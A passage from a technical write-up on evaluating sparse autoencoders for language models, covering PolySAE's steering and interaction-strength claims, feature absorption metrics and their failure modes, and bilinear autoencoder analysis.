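The decoded difference is also usually longer than the fixed vector, and a longer vector tends to move the output further, so a fair comparison scales both to the same length. If they then steer equally well, the nonlinear terms add nothing useful to the direction.

### PolySAE's steering test

Koromilas and colleagues tested steering on GPT-2 Small with 27 compound concepts, such as "Keystone" for the latents "canada" and "oil". For each concept, they wrote 12 neutral prompts that the target word could plausibly follow. They added $\alpha(d_i+d_j)$ to the layer-8 activation at every token and recorded the target's rank among the model's next-token predictions.

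Compared with no steering, PolySAE's vectors improved the target's rank on 230 prompts (71.0%), worsened it on three, and left it unchanged on 91. Averaged by concept, they did better than no steering for all 27 concepts and better than an ordinary SAE's vectors for 21. If the two SAEs were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 21 of 27 would occur about 0.6% of the time. The average advantage over the ordinary SAE was 41.5 ranks.

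Koromilas and colleagues steered the model by adding the first-order directions $d_i$ and $d_j$, as one would with an additive SAE. They did not add the interaction vector $m_{ij}$. The experiment therefore supports the claim that PolySAE's training produces better first-order directions for these concepts, but not their conclusion that the learned interaction directions steer the model. A second measurement is consistent with this interpretation. The average cosine between $d_i+d_j$ and a direction estimated from sentences with and without the concept was 0.372 for PolySAE and 0.311 for the ordinary SAE, though 14 of the 27 concepts were ties.

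Even the narrower claim needs some caution. Koromilas and colleagues drew the concepts from their own examples of PolySAE interactions, which favours PolySAE. The length of $\alpha(d_i+d_j)$ also depends on the lengths of the decoder vectors, which can differ between the two SAEs. They report that the ordinary SAE often failed to change the output at all, and a vector that was too short could explain this. Some of the ordinary SAE's other failures are near misses. For the prompt about a controversial cross-border pipeline, PolySAE produced "Keystone XL" and the ordinary SAE produced "Trans Mountain pipeline", which also carries Canadian oil.

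To test the interactions themselves, one could steer with three vectors of equal length: $d_i+d_j$, the pair's interaction vector, and the interaction vector of a random pair. The random pair is an important control because all of PolySAE's interaction vectors on GPT-2 Small lie in the same 64 dimensions, so many of them may have similar effects. If the "canada × oil" vector raised the rank of "Keystone" and the random one didn't, the interaction would have a specific effect of its own. One could also run the reverse test, subtracting $c_{ij}$ on real sentences about the Keystone pipeline to see whether the model becomes less likely to name it.

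## Testing for feature absorption

A latent labelled "starts with S" may not fire on every token that starts with S. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a latent in a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B that fits this label well, with an F1 of 0.81, but stays off on the token "short". Another latent, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires there instead. This second latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction of a "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly as the main latent does when active, so it adds a similar amount along the probe direction.

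In feature absorption, a specific latent carries a general feature on some tokens, and the general latent fails to fire there. Chanin and colleagues found an example when they asked a language model for the first letter of "short". Ablating the "short" latent had a far larger effect than ablating any other, and the effect disappeared when they first removed the first-letter probe direction from that latent. This shows that the model was using the first-letter information in the "short" latent. Anyone using a general latent as a detector, say for deception, would miss the absorbed cases without knowing it.

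### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be perpendicular unit vectors, where $f_1$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ is the direction for "short". Since "short" starts with S, the activation is $f_1 + f_2$ on "short" and $f_1$ on other S words. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs in which $\delta$ sets the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

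| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| "short" | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

On "short", the main latent's level is $1-\delta$ and the other latent's is 1. The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, but the expected L1 penalty is

$$P(\text{other S words}) + (2-\delta)\,P(\text{"short"})$$

which is lowest at full absorption. The proof lets the "short" latent's decoder vector grow longer as $\delta$ rises, which many SAEs forbid. With vectors of length one, the two levels on "short" sum to $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This still falls, from 2 to 1.41, so the conclusion holds. L0 on "short" stays at 2 until absorption is complete and then drops to 1, which frees a place for another latent in a TopK SAE.

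Small experiments confirm the prediction. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* describes SAEs with four latents, trained on artificial activations made from four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 switched off whenever feature 1 was present. In further variants, the latent for feature 0 activated at the following levels when both features were present at strength 1.

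| How the features occur | General latent's level |
|---|---|
| Specific feature always implies the general one | 0 |
| Same, but the general feature's strength varies (standard deviation 0.1) | 0.20 |
| Specific feature occurs alone 5% of the time | 0.61 |
| Same, with a sparsity penalty four times as high | 0 |

The level of 0.20 shows partial absorption. The specific latent adds a fixed amount of the general feature, so the general latent fires only weakly to supply the rest. When the general feature's strength fell to 0.75, the general latent switched off. In a separate toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues also found clear absorption in a BatchTopK SAE, even though it has no L1 penalty.

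This incentive remains with a polynomial decoder, because setting the interaction terms to zero allows the same solution. A polynomial decoder can also undo a remedy that worked in the toy models, which was to force each latent's encoder and decoder directions to be equal. With an additive decoder, the SAE then recovered the true features, though with some reconstruction error when the features overlapped. If the decoder also has squared terms, absorption can be complete even when the directions match. For example, let the main latent have direction $f_1 - f_2$ and the "short" latent have direction $f_2$, in both encoder and decoder. Let the main latent's squared term add $f_2$ and the "short" latent's squared term add $f_1$. On other S words, only the main latent fires, and the output is $(f_1 - f_2) + f_2 = f_1$. On "short", only the "short" latent fires, and the output is $f_2 + f_1$.

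### The two published scores

Both scores use tokens' first letters as test features because the correct answer is known for every token. The evaluator trains a logistic regression probe for each letter on the language model's activations, then finds the main latents for that letter by sparse probing. If adding another latent to the sparse probe raises its F1 by more than 0.03, that latent also counts as a main latent. This allows for harmless splitting, such as separate latents for capital and lower-case L.

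The original score, by Chanin and colleagues, then takes four steps.

1. Find the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is off. If a letter has more than 200, sample 200.
2. For each of these tokens, prompt the model to name the first letter and estimate the effect of ablating each latent. The output is the correct letter's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) minus the mean logit of the other 25 letters.
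3. Count the token as absorbed if the latent whose ablation lowers this output most leads the next latent by at least 1.0, and its cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025.
4. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and say that any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 should work about as well. They expect the score to undercount absorption, because it misses tokens where the main latent fires weakly or where several latents absorb the feature together. The score also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has already copied the letter to the position where the model answers, so ablating latents on the original token has little effect.

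The SAEBench version, by Karvonen and colleagues, works at every layer because it replaces ablation with projection onto the unit probe direction $p$. A token can count only if the probe classifies it correctly and the main latents contribute less along $p$ than the activation contains:

$$\sum_{i\in \text{main}} z_i\, (d_i\cdot p) < x\cdot p$$

The other latents' contributions must also reach a share $\tau$ of $x\cdot p$. If a token meets these conditions, its absorption score is

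$$\frac{\sum_{i\in \text{abs}} z_i (d_i\cdot p)}{\sum_{i\in \text{abs}} z_i (d_i\cdot p) + \sum_{i\in \text{main}} z_i (d_i\cdot p)}$$

where "abs" is the set of absorbing latents. All other tokens score 0. SAEBench averages over the tokens that the probe classifies correctly and reports one minus the result, so that higher is better.

The default settings make this version very permissive. The share $\tau$ is 0, there is no minimum cosine similarity, and any latent with a positive projection can count as absorbing. If the main latent is off and any other active latent points even slightly towards $p$, the token gets the maximum score of 1.

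Chance can produce a sizeable absorption score even when the main latent fires normally. Suppose 60 other latents are active at level 5, with random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. About half have positive projections, which sum to about 2.5. The negative projections roughly cancel these in the reconstruction, but the score includes only the positive ones. If the main latent contributes 7.5 and the activation's projection is 8, the score is 2.5/(2.5 + 7.5), or 0.25, without any absorption.

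### What a nonlinear decoder breaks

Each score first tests whether the main latents fail to fully capture a feature on a token where the probe detects it. The original score does this using only the probe and the latent activations, so its test works with any decoder. The SAEBench version uses decoder directions, so its test needs replacing when the decoder is nonlinear. The simplest replacement is the original's rule that all main latents must be off. To include partial absorption, an evaluator can also count tokens where the main latent's activation is below, say, a tenth of its median on tokens that start with the letter being tested. The evaluator should standardise the latents before using sparse probing to select the main ones, so that differences in scale don't affect the selection.

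Both scores then rely on decoder directions to identify the latent that supplies the missing contribution. SAEBench uses these directions throughout this step, while the original score uses them for its cosine filter. The original score's ablations are correct only if the evaluator reruns the full decoder.

Two small cases show how decoder directions mislead. The token is "short" with a space before it. The main latent is off, and two others are active, "short" and "leading space". After we subtract the decoder's offset $b$, the activation's projection onto $p$ is 2.

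In the first case, neither latent's decoder direction has any component along $p$, but their interaction adds 2. The reconstruction contains the feature, but a score based on decoder directions attributes it to no latent. In the second case, the "short" latent's first-order term adds 2 along $p$, but the interaction between "short" and "leading space" subtracts 2. "Short" is still counted as having absorbed the feature, even though the reconstruction has lost it.

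| | First-order | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction adds 2: "short" | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Interaction adds 2: "leading space" | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Interaction cancels 2: "short" | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Interaction cancels 2: "leading space" | 0 | −2 | −1 |

Leave-one-out contributions are correct in both cases. Shapley shares also reveal the missed contribution, but in the second case they give "short" a share of 1, although removing it would change nothing along $p$. Leave-one-out is therefore better for deciding whether a latent supplies the feature, while Shapley shares are still useful for dividing the total among latents.

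The original requirement that one latent lead by 1.0 also fails in the first case. If the interaction contributes 6 logits, ablating either latent removes all 6, so neither leads. An evaluator would record no absorption even though the main latent is off and the model still gets the letter from the reconstruction.

### A score that follows the decoder

For a decoder with offset $b$, let $\Delta_j$ be latent $j$'s leave-one-out contribution and define

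$$r_j = \frac{p\cdot\Delta_j}{p\cdot(x-b)}$$

This is the fraction of the feature that disappears from the reconstruction when we set latent $j$ to zero. With an additive decoder, it's close to a ratio that Chanin and colleagues suggest in an appendix, but their ratio doesn't subtract the offset.

1. Keep the tokens where the probe is correct, every main latent is off and $p\cdot(x-b)$ is positive.
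2. Check that the reconstruction contains the feature, for instance that $p\cdot(g(z)-b)$ is at least half of $p\cdot(x-b)$. If it doesn't, record the feature as lost rather than absorbed.
3. Calculate $r_j$ for every active latent.
4. If exactly one latent exceeds the threshold, record single-latent absorption. If several do, switch them off one pair at a time to see whether they act through a shared interaction, and record the group.
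5. Divide each count by the number of tokens with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

In the example where the interaction adds 2, both latents have $r_j = 1$, and switching off both together also removes 2, not 4. The evaluator would record absorption by the pair. In the other example, the token fails step 2.

For partial absorption, Shapley shares $\phi_i$ along $p$ replace the SAEBench fraction:

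$$\frac{\sum_{i\notin\text{main}}\phi_i}{p\cdot(g(z)-b)}$$

If the main latent's share is 0.5 and the reconstruction's total is 2, the fraction is 0.75. Unlike SAEBench's formula, this one includes negative shares, so random contributions tend to cancel.

The threshold for $r_j$ should come from a null level, the rate at which the test finds absorption along meaningless directions. The evaluator draws perhaps 1,000 random unit vectors, substitutes each for $p$, and recalculates $r_j$ on the same tokens. The projection of $x-b$ onto a random vector is often close to zero, which would make the ratio very large, so it helps to keep only the tokens where this projection is about as many standard deviations above its average as it is for the real probe. The 95th percentile of the largest $r_j$ per token is a reasonable threshold. About 5% of tokens will then exceed it by chance, and the evaluator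 should report this rate next to the result.

Uniformly random directions may be too easy a baseline, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. A stricter null uses the difference between two randomly chosen activations. Splitting the probe's training and test data by word rather than by token also matters. If "Short" is in the training set, the probe may learn part of the direction for the word itself, and the "short" latent will then seem to carry the feature "starts with S".

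These tests need a labelled feature. The post *looking for feature absorption automatically* proposes a search that doesn't need labels. It assumes that a general latent and its absorber have similar effects but don't fire together, so it ablates latents that don't fire together and compares the effects on a second SAE's latents. The search can miss absorption that both SAEs share. It could work for a nonlinear decoder if each ablation removes $\Delta_i$ and the evaluator trusts the second SAE's latents.

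### When no single latent absorbs the feature

A flexible decoder can infer "starts with S" from many latents jointly. Suppose that five active latents each add 1 to a sum $s$, and that two hidden ReLU units combine to give

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$$

along the probe direction. This equals 1 whenever $s$ is at least 1, so any one of the five latents is enough. Every leave-one-out contribution is then zero, although the decoder reconstructs the feature perfectly. If the hidden layer instead computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-4)$, all five latents are necessary, and each leave-one-out contribution is 1. The Shapley share is 0.2 per latent in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

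When any of the five latents is enough, "no absorption" would be a misleading label, because someone relying on the main latent still gets a false negative.

The evaluator should therefore report the main latent's recall among tokens where the probe is correct, and the share of the feature that the decoder reconstructs while the main latent is off, $p\cdot(g(z)-b)\,/\,p\cdot(x-b)$. Recall is the most important because it measures the harm from absorption directly and doesn't depend on the decoder. A share near 1 means other latents make up for the main one, and a share near 0 means the SAE has lost the feature.

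The last number is the size of the smallest group of latents whose joint removal halves that reconstructed share. It is 5 when any one latent is enough and 1 when all are necessary. A practical approximation is a greedy search that removes, at each step, the latent whose removal lowers the projection most. This search fails when any one latent is enough, because no single removal has any effect until only one latent is left. Starting from an empty code and adding latents until the feature appears would reveal the redundancy. Both searches decode unusual codes, so the evaluator should prefer combinations of latents that occur on real text.

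An autoencoder with a deep decoder might also have no "starts with S" latent, because the decoder could store the first letter of every word and add the right direction whenever a word latent fires. Sparse probing would still return a best latent, but its F1 would be low, so a high absorption rate for that latent would mean little. The evaluator should report the main latents' F1 and record features without a good main latent separately.

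### How far the published scores can be trusted

The SAEBench absorption metric gives plausible trends for additive SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption increases with dictionary size for all the designs they tested, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and decreases as L0 increases. But Chanin left absorption out of the 2026 audit because it diagnoses one specific failure, so the metric's noise level is unclear.

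Counting absorption differently can also reverse a ranking of SAEs. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, set half of the weights in Gemma-2-2B's attention and MLP layers to zero and compared several SAEs on the resulting model. They report two SAEBench scores: an average absorption fraction, which includes partial absorption, and a full absorption score. Their figures for layer 12 are as follows.

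| SAE and location | Absorption fraction | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE, residual stream | 0.106 | 0.102 |
| Retrained SAE, residual stream | 0.355 | 0.001 |
| Original SAE, MLP output | 0.345 | 0.041 |
| Retrained SAE, MLP output | 0.409 | 0.001 |

The retrained SAE has more absorption on one measure and almost none on the other. Its main latents may fire weakly on many tokens without switching off, or many small positive projections may have inflated the fraction. Neither measure uses ablation, so the disagreement is within SAEBench, not between its score and the original metric. Gupte and colleagues also describe higher values as better for interpretability, which conflicts with their definition of absorption.

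*Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* (Jakub Dvořák, 2026) compares projection with ablation on public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using whether a token is capitalised as the test feature. Under the projection score, 12% of 130 tokens had a single dominant latent, compared with 3% for random directions. Under the ablation score, none of the 727 candidate tokens in Gemma-2-2B or the 273 in Gemma-2-9B had one.

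The difference between 12% and 3% is about 16 tokens against four. If the tokens were independent, chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time, but capitalised words share many properties, so the real uncertainty is greater. The finding of zero absorption for capitalisation is better supported. Gemma-2-9B answered the capitalisation question correctly 91% of the time, and the ablation score found absorption for spelling at the same layer. When Dvořák made the spelling task harder, accuracy fell to about 90%, but the absorption rate for spelling was still 1.7% to 3.5%. If the capitalisation rate had been 1.7% of candidate tokens, the chance of finding none among 273 would be about 1%.

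Dvořák concludes that the projection score over-reports absorption for capitalisation. That is possible, but the ablation score could also be under-reporting it. As Dvořák suggests, the SAE may spread capitalisation over several latents, and the ablation score can't detect that because it requires one latent to dominate. The 1.0 threshold may also be too strict for another prompt, since it comes from a task with 26 possible answers. Dvořák's projection score counts only tokens with a dominant latent, while the SAEBench defaults let any number of latents contribute, so the 12% isn't the figure SAEBench would report.

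The result is self-published, though the code is public. It rests on the one property that had enough tokens, one family of language models and one type of SAE, and Dvořák acknowledges these limits. It's good evidence that the two scores can disagree outside the spelling task, but weak evidence about which one is right. Even on spelling, the ablation score rose from 0.011 to 0.030 as the model's accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, while the projection score stayed near 0.60. So an evaluator should report both scores, along with the model's task accuracy and a null level.

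No absorption result for a nonlinear decoder appears to have been published as of October 2026. Koromilas and colleagues list main findings for PolySAE on probing, reconstruction, interaction weights and steering. PolySAE's higher one-latent F1 could come from fewer gaps in its latents' recall, or equally from better precision. Measuring first-letter recall for PolySAE and an ordinary SAE on Gemma-2-2B would be a good start, because it needs only the probe and the two codes.

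## Checking the interaction terms

A polynomial decoder has a vector $m_{ij}$ for every pair of latents. When both latents are active, it adds this vector to the reconstruction, scaled by $z_iz_j$. Probing, interpretability scoring and absorption tests evaluate latents one at a time, so a dictionary could pass all of them even if its interaction vectors were meaningless.

The PolySAE paper gives the example of the word "train" in an article advising people who "weight train". Two latents are active there, one with top tokens "diet" and "fitness" and the other with "train" and "rail". Their interaction vector might represent composition, changing the railway sense of "train" into the exercise sense. It might only reflect co-occurrence, adding whatever fitness articles about training tend to share, which a separate additive latent could also supply. Or it might correct an error that the two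 first-order terms produce together.

An interaction term can be large even when it only corrects for the overlap between two decoder directions. Suppose two latents have decoder directions of length one that are 60 degrees apart, and the activation has length one and lies halfway between them. If each latent's level is its dot product with the activation, both levels are 0.87, and the first-order terms sum to a vector of length 1.5. An interaction that subtracts 0.5 from that length makes the reconstruction exact.

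This correction lies in the plane of the two decoder directions, whereas Koromilas and colleagues picture composition as leaving that plane. A useful first check is therefore to measure the share of $m_{ij}$'s squared length outside the plane. A low share suggests a correction, but a high share is only weak evidence of composition, because a random vector in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions has on average 99.7% of its squared length outside any plane.

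### Interaction strength and co-occurrence

Koromilas and colleagues define the interaction strength of a pair as

$$B_{ij} = \lambda_2\,\lVert m_{ij}\rVert, \qquad m_{ij} = C^{(2)}(u_i * u_j)$$

where $u_i$ and $u_j$ stand for the first $R_2$ entries of the two latents' rows in $U$. An evaluator should use $|\lambda_2|$, because $\lambda_2$ starts training at −0.5, and if it stays negative the printed formula ranks the strongest pairs last.

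To test whether interaction strength just reflects how often two latents fire together, they ran a TopK PolySAE and an ordinary TopK SAE for GPT-2 Small on a million web texts. They kept the 10,000 latents with the most total activation, which gives about 50 million pairs, and counted the tokens on which both latents of a pair were active. The correlation between PolySAE's interaction strengths and these counts was 0.06. The ordinary SAE has no interaction weights, so they correlated the counts with the covariance of the two latents' activation levels instead, and the correlation was 0.82. They conclude that the polynomial terms capture compositional structure largely independent of surface statistics.

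The two correlations compare different kinds of quantity. $B_{ij}$ comes from the decoder's weights alone, while covariance comes from data and has the co-occurrence rate built into it:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{ij} = p_{ij}\,\mu_{ij} - \mathbb{E}[z_i]\,\mathbb{E}[z_j]$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the share of tokens on which both latents fire, and $\mu_{ij}$ is the average of $z_iz_j$ on those tokens. We should therefore expect a high correlation with co-occurrence whatever the decoder. The covariances of PolySAE's latents probably also track co-occurrence about as closely.

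A fairer comparison would weight each strength by how often and how strongly the pair fires. Ignoring the cubic terms, the average length of the pair's contribution to the reconstruction, over all tokens, is $2|B_{ij}|\,p_{ij}\,\mu_{ij}$. Suppose four pairs have strengths 1, 2, 1 and 2, fire together on 10, 10, 1,000 and 1,000 tokens, and have the same $\mu_{ij}$. The correlation with count is 0 for the unweighted strengths and 0.90 for the weighted ones. Weighting could change PolySAE's correlation just as much, even with the same decoder.

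The weighted version also contains $p_{ij}$, so it wouldn't settle the question either. The correlation of 0.06 is evidence against the idea that PolySAE gives pairs strength in proportion to their frequency, but it doesn't distinguish composition from error correction or noise. A decoder with random weights would also have a correlation near zero.

Koromilas and colleagues are particularly interested in pairs with high strength and low co-occurrence, which they say often correspond to meaningful compositions. But training had the least opportunity to shape these pairs. The decoder computes $m_{ij}$ from two rows of $U$, so it has a vector even for pairs that never fire together, and training adjusted those rows mostly on other tokens. If there were only one mode, $B_{ij}$ would be a number for latent $i$ times a number for latent $j$, and a latent with a long row would look strongly linked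 to every other latent. With 64 modes, links can be specific to a pair, but an evaluator should measure this specificity. One way is to fit $\log|B_{ij}|$ as a sum of one number per latent and report the unexplained variance.

### What the language-model judge measured

Koromilas and colleagues count 292,361 of the 50 million pairs (0.6%) as having non-negligible strength. For 70,000 of these, they gave GPT-4o mini the top tokens of both latents and example sentences in which both fire. GPT-4o mini then scored each sentence from 0 to 1 for how strongly it matches "the composite concept" that the two latents imply. Of the 70,000 pairs, 8,550 (12%) scored above 0.9, and from this they infer that PolySAE adds at least 8,550 compositional concepts to its linear dictionary.

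The judge never receives the interaction vector. Replacing the interaction vectors with random ones and keeping the encoder would give the same 70,000 pairs the same scores. Two latents with accurate labels will often fire together in sentences that contain both concepts, and a judge can reasonably give such a sentence a high score. The decoder affects the result only through $B_{ij}$, which determines which pairs are eligible for judging.

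The 12% is therefore hard to interpret without a base rate, which Koromilas and colleagues don't report for either random pairs that fire together or pairs in an additive SAE. If 10% of weakly interacting pairs also scored above 0.9, strong interactions would account for about 1,550 of the 8,550 pairs, and if 12% did, strong interactions would account for none.

An evaluator could get the base rate from three control groups:

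- PolySAE pairs with negligible strength that fire together as often as the strong pairs, and whose latents are as interpretable on their own.
- Pairs from an additive SAE, matched in the same way.
- The strong pairs themselves, but with sentences in which latent $i$ fires alongside a different partner. If the scores stay high, the judge is paying little attention to latent $j$.

With 2,000 pairs per group, the difference between two rates near 12% is uncertain by about two percentage points either way. The rule for turning sentence scores into a pair score also has to be fixed in advance, and the PolySAE paper doesn't state one. If each sentence independently had a 5% chance of scoring above 0.9, a pair judged by the best of ten sentences would pass 40% of the time.

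Counting pairs also overstates the number of concepts if several latents have similar meanings. For example, "star" with "coffee" and "star" with "tea" might both represent "Starbucks". Merging pairs whose interaction vectors are nearly parallel and whose sentences overlap would give a better count.

### Ranking and testing pairs

The evaluator should start with the pairs of latents that change the reconstruction most. For each pair, the evaluator calculates the length of the interaction term, including the cubic terms that involve only those two latents, on every token where both fire. The evaluator should report the average length over those tokens separately from the share of all tokens where both fire. A pair that adds a vector of length 3 on one token in 100,000 contributes less overall than a pair that adds a vector of length 0.05 on one token in 100, but it is more likely to represent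 a compound such as "Starbucks". Ranking pairs by average length and requiring at least, say, 50 tokens where both latents fire keeps rare compounds in the list and removes pairs with almost no data.

The evaluator then needs to compare the top pairs with shuffled ones. For each pair $(i,j)$, the evaluator replaces $j$ with a latent $k$ that is about as active and fires together with $i$ about as often. The evaluator can then compare the two pairs on the judge's score and on how much the squared error rises when the pair's interaction item is removed. To test the decoder as a whole, the evaluator can copy $U$, shuffle the copy's rows among latents of similar frequency, use the copy only for the interaction terms, and refit the output columns $C^{(2)}$ and $C^{(3)}$. If the error is about as low as it is after the same refit with the original rows, the specific pairings PolySAE learned matter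 little.

It also matters whether one latent alone explains the context. Some of the PolySAE paper's third-order examples fail this check. In one, the latents have the top tokens "Army, Force, Navy", "Israel, Israeli, Jewish" and "IDF", and they fire on the token "IDF". In another, a latent for "cents" fires on the token "cents" alongside latents for percentages and currencies. In both examples, one latent is enough to explain the token, although the others may describe its setting. Koromilas and colleagues found these triples by taking a strong pair and adding whichever other active latent had the highest cubic score, after filtering out stopword-like latents. Some latent will always have the highest score, so the triples need a base rate as much as the pairs do.

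We can quantify this check by comparing the precision of two latents together with the precision of each alone. Suppose "star" and "coffee" both fire on all 100 "Starbucks" tokens in a sample. "Star" also fires on 900 other tokens and "coffee" on 400, with 25 of these in common. As a detector for "Starbucks", the star latent has a precision of 10%, the coffee latent 20% and the combination 80%, so the combination is more informative than either latent. If "coffee" alone had a precision of 80%, there would be no need to invoke composition.

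Even the 80% describes only the code, and an additive SAE could have the same code. To test the interaction vector, the evaluator should remove the interaction and compare the increase in error on the 100 "Starbucks" tokens with the increase on the 25 other tokens where both latents fire. If the vector represents composition, the error should increase much more on "Starbucks". If the increases are similar, co-occurrence explains the vector better than composition does. Testing whether the language model uses the vector requires the interaction contrast or a steering test with $m_{ij}$ itself, because the published steering experiment used only first-order directions.

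### Planting interactions

On real activations nobody knows which interactions exist, so it also helps to build data where the answer is known. A simple generator is

$$x = \sum_i a_i f_i + \beta\sum_{(i,j)\in P} a_ia_j\,h_{ij} + \text{noise}$$

where $a_i$ is the level of a true feature, $f_i$ its direction, $P$ a list of planted pairs and $h_{ij}$ a separate direction for each of them. The pairs should cover both levels of co-occurrence, with and without an interaction.

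| | Fires together often | Fires together rarely |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction planted | should rank high | should rank high if there is enough data |
| No interaction | should rank low | should rank low |

A method that tracks only co-occurrence would rank the whole left column high. Adding a few pairs with overlapping directions $f_i$ and $f_j$ but no planted interaction would test whether the method mistakes corrections for composition. The evaluator first matches the trained latents to the true features, then reports how many planted pairs appear among the top-ranked pairs and how closely their interaction vectors align with $h_{ij}$.

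Each feature of a planted pair must sometimes fire without the other. Otherwise, decoders with and without an interaction may fit the data equally well, as with latents A and B in the discussion of ablation. An SAE might also learn a dedicated latent for the planted compound. That would lower the pair's rank even though the dictionary has captured the compound, so such cases should be counted separately.

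PolySAE's rank limits what it can recover. If the test plants 200 pairs whose directions $h_{ij}$ are all perpendicular, a 64-dimensional interaction space can contain at most 32% of their squared length on average. Running the test both with these directions and with directions drawn from a 64-dimensional space would distinguish this limit from training failures.

The generator should also run with $\beta = 0$, where every interaction the method finds is a false positive. Li used a related control for image models, training SAEs on Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the real activations. This control would suit interaction terms well because Gaussian data have no structure beyond their mean and covariance, so any interaction PolySAE learned on them could only be compensating for the limits of its encoder and decoder. The strengths of those interactions would show how large an interaction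 can get through compensation alone.

### Repeating across training seeds

Koromilas and colleagues report no repeated training runs for the interaction analysis. An interaction can recur in a second run only if all of its latents do. In Li's three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched latents had nearly the same ablation effect in an SAE trained from another seed. If latents recurred independently, both latents in a pair would recur about 1%, 17% and 49% of the time, and all three in a triple about 0.2%, 7% and 34%. These SAEs were additive and trained on image models, so the figures are only a rough guide to PolySAE.

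Li's controls are worth copying because they show that a lenient test doesn't explain why matched latents passed. None of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, and only one of 5,120 passed when it was trained on Gaussian data. None of 4,608 passed when Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled which latents counted as matches.

For PolySAE, the evaluator would first match latents by what they add to the reconstruction, as Li's more accurate rule does, and keep the pairs in which both latents have a good match. On tokens where the original pair fires, let $t$ be the pair's interaction item and $t'$ the item of the matched pair in the second run. The error

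$$\frac{\sum\lVert t'-t\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert t\rVert^2}$$

is 0 for a perfect match, and Li's bound of 0.25 is a reasonable threshold. The control gives latent $i$ a wrong partner in the second run. The evaluator should report how many pairs lack matching latents as well as how many pass, because the pass rate among well-matched pairs can look good when hardly any pairs qualify.

The interaction space may be more stable than individual pairs. On GPT-2 Small, the columns of $C^{(2)}$ span up to 64 of 768 dimensions. The average squared cosine of the principal angles between two such spaces is 1 if they coincide and about 0.08 if they are random. A value of 0.9 alongside a low pass rate for pairs would mean that PolySAE learns nearly the same interaction space each time but divides the interactions among latents differently.

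### Reading a bilinear latent from its weights

Bilinear autoencoders have published results on this very contrast. Their interactions are between coordinates of the activation, not between learned latents, and each latent contains its interactions in a matrix $W_i$. The matrix's eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ and eigenvectors $v_k$ give the latent's level as a weighted sum of squares:

$$z_i = x^{\top}W_ix = \sum_k \lambda_k\,(v_k\cdot x)^2$$

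The latent $z = x_1x_2$, which multiplies two coordinates, has eigenvalues ½ and −½, and its eigenvectors point along the sum and the difference of the coordinates. At $x = (2, 3)$ the squared readings along these eigenvectors are 12.5 and 0.5, so the level is ½ × 12.5 − ½ × 0.5 = 6, which matches 2 × 3. From the eigenvalues and eigenvectors, the evaluator learns without any data which directions the latent reads, how heavily it weights each one, and which ones raise or lower its level.

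Dooms and colleagues applied this to layer 18 of Qwen 3.5. Five dimensions captured most composite latents well, while fully quadratic latents nearly always used many more. The composite latents are low-rank partly by design, because training lets each one mix only about 16 of the 16,384 available products on average. Dooms and colleagues note that the low-dimensional structure doesn't emerge unless the design requires it.

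Eigenvectors don't show what a latent means, so Dooms and colleagues project real activations onto a latent's three main directions and look at the tokens. One latent takes positive values on "for instance" and "for example" and negative values on other uses of "for". Another arranges uses of "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol. Dooms and colleagues chose these examples. In an earlier paper, Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 candidates and found nonlinear structure in roughly half. They also showed four latents they hadn't selected. One of these responds to "world" and "global" on one side and to "believe" and "think" on the other. They suggest that the two groups share a subspace without any deeper connection, so a tidy geometry can hold unrelated concepts. Neither paper tests the latents by ablation, which Dooms and colleagues leave to future work.

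### Stable subspaces and unstable latents

Because the map $A$ from $X = xx^{\top}$ to its reconstruction $\hat{X}$ is linear, two bilinear autoencoders can be compared exactly from their weights:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(A,A') = \frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(A^{\top}A')}{\lVert A\rVert_F^2+\lVert A'\rVert_F^2}$$

This is Dooms and Gauderis's version of the formula. The later paper prints it with the matrix of dot products between latents in place of $A$. That would make the result depend on the order of the latents, so the earlier version is safer.

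Dooms and Gauderis found a similarity above 99% between autoencoders trained from different seeds. Dooms and colleagues then compared atomic, composite and quadratic versions. The overall similarity stayed high, but individual latents agreed even less across versions than the 15–50% found within one version. They conclude that different priors recover the same input subspace with different dictionary entries. Chance can't explain the high overall similarity, because two random 8,192-dimensional subspaces of the 524,800-dimensional product space would have a similarity of about 1.6%.

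Much of the agreement is nevertheless expected from linear algebra. A linear autoencoder that minimises squared error and uses the same weights to encode and decode learns the subspace of the leading principal components. Any set of perpendicular axes in that subspace gives the same reconstruction, so any preference for one set comes from the sparsity penalty. Agreement between priors is more informative than agreement between seeds, because an atomic latent can't take the form of an arbitrary matrix, but it is still agreement about the subspace.

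This freedom can invalidate a latent's label. Suppose one latent responds to years and another to the United States. An autoencoder could replace them with their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$, without changing any $\hat{X}$. Each new latent would mix the two concepts, so the label "years" would fit neither. For example, on a token where the old activations were 4 and 0, both new activations would be 2.83.

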